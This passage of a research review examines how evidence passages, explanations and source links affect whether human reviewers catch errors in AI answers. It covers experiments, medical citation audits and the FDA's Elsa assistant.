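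Overall accuracy would be even more misleading with a better AI. Suppose 5% of answers were wrong and each group still accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates. Accuracy would then be 90% with the article, 84% with passages and 95% with explanations. The explanation group would have the highest accuracy while still missing about 60% of the errors. In practice the rates would probably change, since people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare, but that would be unlikely to improve detection.

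Participants' confidence also did not show which kind of support let errors through. It averaged 4.1 out of 5 with the article and 4.2 in the other two groups. An office could not find this out by asking its staff whether they felt sure of their checks.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

Irons and colleagues explain the result with an older idea from research on automation. Automating the search for information tends to improve people's performance, but automating the judgment is riskier because people disengage from the task, know less about the case and become worse at noticing errors. The passages saved people the search but left them to compare the text with the answer, while most of the explanations already included that comparison.

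Participants who saw explanations trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the other groups did, but they did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article. Across all participants, those who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57, while trust in the supporting material had almost no relation to acceptance. The direction of cause is unclear. Reading repeated justifications may make the answers seem reliable, or people who have accepted nearly every answer may conclude that the AI must be good.

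The experiment cannot fully test this account, because the explanations differed from the passages in more than one way. They were AI text rather than original text, and they usually included a verdict, which the passages did not. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of different parts of such support. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an assistant that checks sentences written by Google's Gemini model. It searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a judgment with a confidence score. One group of online workers checked sentences without the assistant, and nine other groups saw different parts of its output. All of them could also search the web themselves.

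The main comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time. Search results with selected quotations were the only support that significantly raised overall accuracy, from about 69% to 73.3%. When the assistant's hidden judgment was right, people with this evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided, so the evidence did no measurable harm. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and judgment together did best when the assistant was right, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Neither reasoning without a judgment nor a judgment alone did significant harm.

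This result supports the distinction between searching and judging, but it also shows that a verdict did the most harm when something else on the screen backed it up. That raises a concern about the court tool in Los Angeles, which shows a recommendation, an explanation and quotations together. Even good quotations may not keep a reviewer from being misled by the verdict above them. Following that tool would lead to fewer errors, though, because it was right far more often than the assistant was on these 280 sentences.

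In a later round, the same pool of workers were more accurate without help, scoring 82.7% across the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer helped them significantly, and the full output, with judgments and confidence scores, made them less accurate than they were without it.

### Answers that combine several facts

Passages were less helpful when the answer drew on several parts of the article. Irons and colleagues compared simple answers, which gave the location or the technology, with synthesized ones, which listed threats or recommendations or summarized the main finding. The type of support did not significantly affect accuracy on simple answers. On synthesized answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction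 for multiple comparisons.

Explanations and passages again led to opposite mistakes. People with explanations accepted far more synthesized answers than the other groups, perhaps because agreeing was easier than checking a list. People with passages accepted fewer than people with the article. The researchers suggest that people preferred to reject an answer when three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm it, which seems likely. For example, the correct list of threats to the capercaillie includes predators, changes in spring weather and the loss of eggs and chicks. A reader who finds only two of these in the passages cannot tell whether the AI invented the third or the search program missed it.

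This analysis was exploratory and used only three articles, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the theory that support helps when it makes checking easy. A reviewer can check a place name with three paragraphs, but needs to know what is in the rest of the file to check a summary of someone's medical history.

### How far the result applies to real tools

The instruction to justify every answer probably made the explanations more harmful. A model asked to look for mistakes would have flagged more of the wrong answers, and people might then have caught more of them. The 40% figure therefore applies to a tool that justifies its own output, not to every AI explanation. Such tools are common, since a chatbot that gives an answer and then its reasons does much the same thing.

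An explanation that argues both sides may do less harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. People who read the model's full reasoning and people who read arguments for and against the answer were equally accurate, at 60.4%. But the published figures imply that those who read both sides rejected about 53% of the wrong answers, compared with 45% for those who read the reasoning, about 42% for those who read a one-sided justification and 47% for those who read no explanation. Each group had only 25 people, who saw four wrong answers each, so the group that read both sides rejected only about 6 to 11 more wrong answers than the other groups. These differences are consistent with the CSIRO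 result but too small to settle which kind of explanation a tool should give.

Another weakness of the CSIRO experiment is that the researchers had to invent the wrong answers, and nobody knows whether these resemble the mistakes the model would make by itself. The misread employer's letter in the benefit appeal would be harder to spot than a Scottish study wrongly placed in Canada. People shown passages might catch fewer than 81% of such errors. The experiment by Jain and colleagues is stronger on this point because its errors were real.

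People given passages or explanations also could not open the article. In most tools with links, a reviewer who doubts a passage can read the page around it. With that access, the passages group would probably have rejected fewer right answers, and some people might not have been misled by a bad explanation. Irons and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of support together for this reason, but they did not test the idea.

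The experiment also measures the effect of support once people look at it. The researchers excluded responses from people who had hardly opened their support, and replaced participants who had hardly opened it on two or more of the three articles. The experiment does not measure whether people would open links without such a rule.

Finally, the participants had little at stake. They earned about $12 an hour for a 17-minute task, and no one's benefits or home depended on the result. Professional reviewers probably care more and know their material better, but they also have quotas to meet and have already reviewed hundreds of similar files.

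### Evidence from professionals

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with professional reviewers. The nearest evidence, from medicine, is mixed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Among lay people, a written AI explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong. A prediction without an explanation raised accuracy by 8.6 points when right and lowered it by 14.6 when wrong. The effects of showing pictures of similar cases, which are closer to retrieved evidence, fell in between.

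The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, and they found that medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task. But the task was so hard that, without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. They had very little accuracy to lose, so the result is weak evidence that experts resist bad advice.

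Radiologists did best with explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each, with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. This may be partly because the step-by-step prompt also produced slightly better diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

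The radiologists' handling of wrong diagnoses is more relevant to error detection. They followed about 30% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and about the same share when it gave little or no explanation. When the AI listed five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Explanations did not always make the radiologists more likely to accept errors, but the format mattered a great deal. The radiologists could also see the scan, whereas the CSIRO participants who received explanations could not see the article.

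Experience alone does not adequately protect reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

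Clinicians also have doubts about highlighted source text. In workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts details from ultrasound reports, a main concern was that highlights might falsely reassure people, leading them to skim important fields and miss errors. The closest professional equivalent of the CSIRO task is checking data for medical reviews. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* examined this in six reviews then under way, but it compared human checking of AI extractions with the traditional process and did not vary the support that the checkers saw.

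## Listed sources in question answering and fact-checking: whether people open them

The CSIRO results apply only to people who look at the evidence they are given, and most people reading a chatbot's answer ignore the links beneath it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that listing sources reduced overreliance, although participants were free to ignore the links and opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had any.

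### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering, participants saw an answer from Theta, a fictional AI. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and had made half of them wrong without telling the participants. Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both the explanation and the links. Each person saw one right and one wrong answer in each format. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

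| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Opened a source when the AI was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a source when the AI was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |

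The second row shows the error detection rate. Sources alone raised it by ten percentage points, from about 67 of the 308 people to 98. Explanations lowered it, as experiments with earlier AI systems had often found. Many assistants now give both, but with both, people caught hardly more errors than with the answer alone.

Sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy here, at about 53%, but as in the CSIRO experiment, the best format would change if the AI were wrong less often. If the AI were right nine times in ten and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

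The detection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. A tribunal officer doesn't usually start with a false belief about the file she is reviewing, so the differences between formats are more useful than the rates themselves.

Participants differed widely in how often they opened sources, which the average rate doesn't show. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Those 45 account for more than half of the answers for which anyone opened a source. If reviewers behaved the same way, the chance that someone checked a claim would depend heavily on which reviewer got the file.

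Opening a source helped, but people who did so still usually answered incorrectly when the AI was wrong. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who left the sources closed, and some of that difference may exist because careful people open more links. The researchers had found the sources relevant and mostly accurate, but the links led to whole web pages, where the reader still had to find the fact. For the Brazil question, two of the three links led to pages about Brazil alone, so someone who opened only one of those would probably not have learned the continent's population. People took 2.1 minutes per answer on average when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

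### Checking a source or trusting an answer because it has one

A link can improve a decision when the reader checks it, but even an unopened link can change the decision by making the answer look well founded.

Opening the link matters most when the source is bad. Suppose the assistant links its sentence about the woman's return to work to the employer's letter, which only offers her part-time hours. If the officer opens the letter and reads it carefully, she rejects the sentence. If the link leads to something unrelated, such as a hospital parking form, she learns that it doesn't support the sentence, which she should then trust no more than an unsourced answer. But if she takes the link as a sign of careful work and doesn't open it, she will trust the sentence more in both cases and is more likely to miss the error.

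Kim and colleagues found signs of both effects. Sources made people more confident even when the AI was wrong, which fits a credibility signal. But people also accepted fewer wrong answers, and a credibility signal alone should have made them accept more. Warren and colleagues suggest that, with so few clicks, the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sites than from their content. That could explain why people accepted more right answers, but not why they accepted fewer wrong ones.

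In their comments, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when the sources contradicted it, and 29 wrote that they had done so when it gave no sources. The second group took missing links as a warning. Each participant saw answers with and without links, so the missing ones stood out. Readers would not get this warning from a tool that puts a link after every sentence.

All of these sources were real and relevant, so the experiment cannot show how bad links affect readers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. Participants read Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with search results, on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw the answers without references, while others saw references that were either valid or invalid, for example because they were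 hallucinated or broken.

In Li and Aral's study, references raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and whether the references were valid made no measurable difference. This is strong evidence that links work as a credibility signal, since a broken link gives a reader nothing to check. The effect was significant for only three of the nine subject areas, though, and it was larger among people without a college degree. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so some of them were presumably checking. Li and Aral measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, so they did not show that invalid references lead to worse decisions.

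Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, report a similar result on weaker evidence. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a web search on the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

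Ding and colleagues state in their summary that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their regression, trust was 0.39 points higher with valid citations than with none, and 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones. The difference between random citations and none is therefore only about 0.13 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

The gap between valid and random citations is also odd. Participants saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it to show the web address, and they did this for just 9.8% of the answers with citations. In the other answers, random and valid citations looked the same. Much of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the groups. The analysis makes such differences look more certain than they are because it treats ten ratings by one person as ratings by ten people.

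When people checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.6, about the same as for answers without citations. Checking may have removed any trust the citation had added, but people who already doubt an answer are also more likely to check it. Seeing a random citation did not measurably lower people's trust in later answers.

The presence of links is a poor signal of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an audit of answers to questions about the news, found that models that cited more were not more accurate. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and an accuracy of 85.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, 84.7%, and an accuracy of 93.7%.

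None of these experiments combined bad links, a record of who opened them, and questions with known answers. The work by Kim and colleagues lacked only the bad links, while the work by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues lacked only the questions with known answers. Unsupported citations probably make reviewers accept more errors, but these experiments do not measure how many more.

### How often people open a source

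People open few sources in commercial products as well. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. People clicked ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, the highest rates in the study. They were generally satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in an AI Overview. They also clicked ordinary search results on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% on pages without one.

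Higher stakes may not be enough to make people open listed sources. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on health questions in which people clicked links only about 7% of the time. In their own experiment, however, most people opened everything.

| Study | What counted as opening a source | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking at least one of three links | 26% of answers with sources |
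| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Clicking a reference | About 12% on ChatGPT, the highest rate |
| Warren and colleagues | Clicking a box to show a document on the same page | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

Warren and colleagues asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false with a certainty score, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. The groups differed only in the explanation they saw, which either justified the verdict,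 gave the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, or just restated the verdict and certainty score.

Only three of the 208 people opened no documents at all. The most obvious reason is that the text appeared next to the claim, so nobody had to visit another website and search it. The setting probably helped too. After each claim, the researchers asked participants what they had based their decision on and listed the evidence as an option, which may have reminded them to open it for the next claim. People may also check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the click rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. An office that pilots a tool with observers in the room could easily overestimate how much its staff will check.

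Explanations reduced checking. Among people who saw only the restated verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with full explanations. Kim and colleagues found a smaller, not quite significant difference in the same direction. Yet in the fact-checking experiment, people with full explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The three groups accepted between 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts and between 71% and 76% of the right ones. The full explanations quoted the documents, so readers could do some of the checking without opening them.

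Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to assess the AI well whichever explanation they saw. Their design can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, while in an office that choice means more work on a file that may be fine. The acceptance rates might differ if participants had to do the research.

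The researchers had removed the sources' names so that familiar ones would not sway anyone. Participants looked for other signs of credibility instead, and some trusted documents more because they contained statistics. So even readers who open the evidence may judge it by its appearance. Records of opened pages do not show whether this happened. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), for example, tracked which outside sources people visited to check a chatbot's answers, but not what they saw there.

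### Less trust in the AI, but no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether readers correct a text when they see that it is poorly supported. They compared PaperTrail, the interface that marks unsupported claims and omissions, with ordinary source links. The 26 participants, scientists and engineers at NASA, edited one draft with each. Both drafts were about 300 words long and concerned four papers about Mars exploration. The first compared the papers, and the second defended one of them against likely criticism.

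Participants trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail than with ordinary links, averaging 3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.2. They edited the drafts about as much in both cases, scoring 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links on a scale where 1 means that a person changed nothing. With ordinary links, people who trusted the AI more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06.

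Lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it may have led to better editing. The score counts changed words rather than corrected errors, so fixing one wrong crew size in a draft would have been useful but hardly changed the score. With 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

Time pressure was part of the problem. Participants had a suggested limit of 20 minutes for each draft, and PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half of them mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants rated PaperTrail less usable than ordinary links (4.5 compared with 5.1), and some found the screen cluttered. A court attorney with four minutes for each file is under more pressure than the participants were, and a warning that an answer is weak is of little use to a reviewer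 who has no time to act on it.

### Designs that prompt people to check

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing, try to make people think before they accept an answer. One such design has people decide before they see the AI's answer. In the benefit appeal, the officer would record whether she thinks the woman went back to work before seeing the assistant's conclusion. She could not simply copy the assistant, and any disagreement would give her a reason to open the letter.

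The drawback is that she has to look for the evidence herself, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forcing people to engage with explanations made them less satisfied. They also cite work in which withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often made people take longer and did not reliably help them decide when to rely on the AI. They warn that people work around a tool or abandon it if it slows them down too much. An office could limit the extra work by asking for a first decision only on the most important findings, though none of these experiments tested that.

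Another design replaces the recommendation with evidence for and against each option. If the question is how far the woman can walk, the assistant would list the pages that suggest 50 metres and the pages that suggest less, and leave the conclusion to the officer. This suits decisions that require weighing both sides, but it gives the reviewer more to read. Warren and colleagues note that few studies have tested this use of evidence, so how much time it takes and whether users accept it are largely unknown. Palod and colleagues tested AI-written arguments for and against, not evidence from source documents.

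A milder version shows the evidence before the answer but doesn't ask users for a decision first. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built one for food scientists. It retrieves facts from a database covering more than 155,000 scientific papers, and users can inspect those facts before seeing its answer. They can also correct a bad search and have the tool answer again. Lee and colleagues designed it after watching five people use an ordinary chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. These people tended to stick to the answer they had read and to trust the tables too much, even though the researchers had planted errors.

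Six people with food-science experience then tried VArify. They inspected evidence before seeing the answer and traced some discrepancies back to their source. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the new order led to better decisions or how much extra time it took. Lee and colleagues also found that users could not verify information missing from both the search results and their own knowledge, a limit that applies to all of these designs. If the assistant's search never finds the nurse's note on page 55, the officer will not see it in a list of evidence for and against, or in evidence shown before the answer. Deciding first would help her only if she read that far into the file herself.

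## Medical answers and drug review: whether the cited source supports the claim

Opening a source only helps if it supports the statement. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, an automated test of whether cited sources support medical answers, and reports results for five language models. The best of them, a version of GPT-4 that could search the web, gave links that worked 99% of the time but supported only 69% of its statements. A journal version followed in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

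### How SourceCheckup judges an answer

Wu and colleagues started with 1,200 web pages. They took 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's guides for patients, from UpToDate, a reference work for physicians, and from a Reddit forum where the public puts questions to doctors. The test then runs in five steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question from each page.
2. The model under test gives a short answer and lists web addresses as its sources.
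3. GPT-4 splits the answer into statements that someone could check one at a time. A sentence that gives the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women becomes two statements.
4. Software downloads the text of each address and discards any that don't load.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source, so an answer with six statements and two sources needs 12 comparisons. A statement counts as supported if at least one source contains the evidence for it.

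The last rule is lenient because a statement passes if any link in the answer supports it, even one that belongs to a different sentence. Wu and colleagues chose it because some models put a link after each statement while others listed them all at the end. The rule is also stricter than the usual measure of citation recall, because a statement fails if it takes two sources together to support it.

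GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being evaluated, so three physicians checked its judgments by independently assessing 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. It agreed with individual physicians 81% to 88% of the time, and they agreed with one another 83% to 88% of the time, so it was about as reliable as another physician. It did no worse on additional pairs from Anthropic's Claude, so there was no sign that it favored its own answers. The physicians disagreed with each other on about one pair in seven, which suggests that whether a page supports a medical statement is sometimes a matter of opinion and that small differences between models shouldn't count for much.

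### Working links and supporting links

Wu and colleagues collected the answers in January 2024. Only the first model in the table could search the web.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
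| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The four models without search had to produce URLs from memory, and 31% to 59% of those URLs failed, depending on the model. Archived copies existed for at most 6.5% of any model's failed URLs, so the models had probably invented most of them. Of the URLs that worked, 44% to 68% supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

Search therefore removed nearly all the fabricated citations but left many statements without support. Some of these statements were counted as unsupported because the answer had no links. GPT-4 with search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, although the prompt asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, roughly 87% of statements in the answers with links were supported, and about 68% of those answers were supported throughout. These rates are better than the headline figures,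 but a physician reading an answer with links would still have faced about a one-in-three chance that it contained at least one unsupported statement.

GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions written from Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. Each Mayo Clinic question has its answer on one page that a search engine can find. Questions from the public are more open-ended, often need several sources and sometimes rest on a false premise. The lower figure is probably the better guide for patients whose problems don't match a textbook heading.

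SourceCheckup measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and either can hold without the other. Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, put 216 questions from clinicians to a hospital's in-house version of GPT-4 in spring 2024. Medical librarians compared the answers with their own summaries for the same questions and found that 83% of the answers contained every critical point. The model also gave references, though the prompt had not requested them. The librarians looked up 162 references from a random sample of the answers and could confirm that only 60 existed. A clinician who rejected every answer with an invented reference would have lost many correct ones.

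### Newer models and clinical tools

All of these models are long out of date, and the newer measurements don't repeat the same test. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* compared the model's citations on orthopedic guidelines with the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49.34% of the citations had every detail right. The paper treats this as an upper limit on reliability, because a fully correct citation can still fail to support the claim. The true limit could be higher, since the grading counted a small typo as heavily as a badly wrong title, and a reader could still find the right paper despite a typo. Also, only one medical student graded each answer.

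The closest recent measurement of whether cited sources support the claims is a 2026 test of research agents by Onweller and colleagues. The test was not medical, but it found the same pattern Wu and colleagues had found two years earlier, in which links nearly always work but the cited sources often don't support the claims.

*Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of surgical information from nine chatbots, found that four of them, including ChatGPT-5, gave no references until the prompt requested them. All nine gave references when asked.

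Tools built for clinicians may do better, because they search a narrower and more reliable set of sources. OpenEvidence, for example, answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites it. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes an evaluation in which physicians rated its recommendations as clear, relevant and well supported by citations, and said that seeing official guidelines made them more confident. These ratings are weak evidence that the sources support the recommendations, because Li and Aral found that references raised the public's trust whether or not they were valid, and physicians may be no different. Checking that support would require comparing the statements with the cited sources, as SourceCheckup does.

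*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. SourceCheckup does not address the third question. For example, a guideline may fully support a dose for adults, so the citation passes the support check, but the advice is dangerous if the patient is six years old.

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians described how they check a model's output. Some relied on gut feeling or asked the model more questions. Others looked at the references, and one preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources. Checking an answer's source is sensible, but a link to a respected journal doesn't show that the article supports the model's claim.

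### Elsa, the FDA's assistant for its staff

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices can be sold in the country. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) lists summarizing reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and reviewing clinical trial plans among Elsa's first uses. A reviewer who relies on an invented or misread study could misjudge the safety of a drug that millions of people will take.

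Later that month the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told an industry meeting that Elsa could not hallucinate because it had to give citations when staff worked on documents. According to *FDA* (2025), an article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, he then limited the claim to cases where staff used Elsa with a document library and it had to cite the documents. Without a library, he said, it could hallucinate like any other large language model.

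Even the narrower claim is too strong. Software that requires every answer to cite a document in the library can prevent citations to invented documents, but the model can still misread a real document or cite one for something it learned in training.

In July, CNN published accounts from current and former staff. According to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*, three employees said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." NBC Palm Springs (2025), which carried a version of CNN's story, adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents that reviewers need to assess safety and effectiveness. The accounts are good evidence that the problem occurred, but they are anonymous and give no error rate, which makes it hard to judge how often.

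The agency did not really dispute them. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, replied that staff did not have to use Elsa. According to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, he also told CNN that most of them used it for its "organization abilities", such as finding studies and summarizing meetings. But finding studies is the task in which an invented study does harm. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* reports that Walsh acknowledged Elsa was no different from other large language models in this respect.

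Walsh made a better argument in June, when he pointed out that FDA work passes through several layers of review, and that training and pop-up messages remind staff to verify what Elsa produces. But the extra layers add little safety unless each reviewer opens the sources instead of assuming that an earlier reviewer did.

Since then, the FDA has switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini. It released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. In its announcement, the FDA says it has merged more than 40 data sources and systems into one platform, HALO, and begun connecting Elsa to it, so that staff no longer have to upload documents to each chat. This should help with the employees' complaint about missing documents. Elsa can also read scanned pages and search a store of web data, although it has no direct connection to the internet.

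It is unclear whether Elsa now invents or misreads fewer studies. The announcement states that human experts verify all of its inputs, analysis and outputs, but it gives no error rate and does not list links to supporting passages among the new features. Checking everything would take a lot of time. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, and warns that such cuts could leave too few people to verify the output. He also worries that reviewers who rarely read the primary evidence will get worse at noticing errors in it, and that one retrieval mistake could spread through a whole review now that the systems are connected.

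Companies can't check Elsa's output for FDA reviewers. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that the agency does not share that output with outsiders unless a statute explicitly allows it. If Elsa summarizes an application wrongly, the company may therefore never see the summary. The firm suggests that applicants make each conclusion easy to trace to the underlying tables, so that reviewers can verify it quickly. This is good advice even without AI, and it gives some of the work of linking claims to evidence to the applicants, who know the evidence best.

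It is also hard to say who is now responsible for fixing any faults. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh has left too. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes an expert who finds it unclear who leads the agency's AI work. Makary's acting successor called AI a top priority, but *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that he also resigned, effective December 4. The tools remain in use under a new name. The agency has called them "super intelligence" since an executive order in September, according to an FDA web page (2026).

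### What clinicians do with explanations and wrong advice

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Their summary says that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could also increase trust in incorrect recommendations. The detailed results are more mixed:

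| Effect of explanations | Raised it | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance with the AI (13 studies) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Trust and similar attitudes (10 studies) | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Part of the disagreement comes from whether the AI was right. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, perhaps by exposing the mistake. The difference may depend on whether the explanation gave clinicians something to check, but the review doesn't group the studies this way.

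The review has limited relevance to evidence links. Its search ended in May 2025. Of its 45 studies, only three used large language models, 29 concerned images or video, and just two took place in working clinics. Few of the explanations studied are likely to have resembled a link from a sentence to a source page.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* presents a method that checks each claim in a medical answer separately, traces it to a source and corrects it where necessary. Linking claims to sources may well make clinicians trust an answer more, but this is useful only if trust increases more for correct answers than for wrong ones. A trial would have to include some bad links to test this.

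Trust may not predict what clinicians do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Slightly more than half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of the wrong ones. They rejected 16% of the correct ones.

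Participants may have accepted wrong advice slightly more often than reported, because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. The participants were an online panel with unverified qualifications, and nurses don't usually make diagnoses alone. But the conditions should have favored caution, because the AI was wrong about as often as it was right and participants were told so case by case.

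### When the assistant is better than its reviewer

All this assumes that the person checking has something to add. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, so its lead was not limited to rare diseases. It isn't obvious why a physician who gets nearly two-thirds of the very hard cases wrong should be the one to approve the system's answers to them.

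A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, f the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects, e the error detection rate, and q the chance that the reviewer's own answer is right after she rejects a wrong one. If she replaces a right diagnosis with a different one, the result is wrong, so:

Assisted accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)eq

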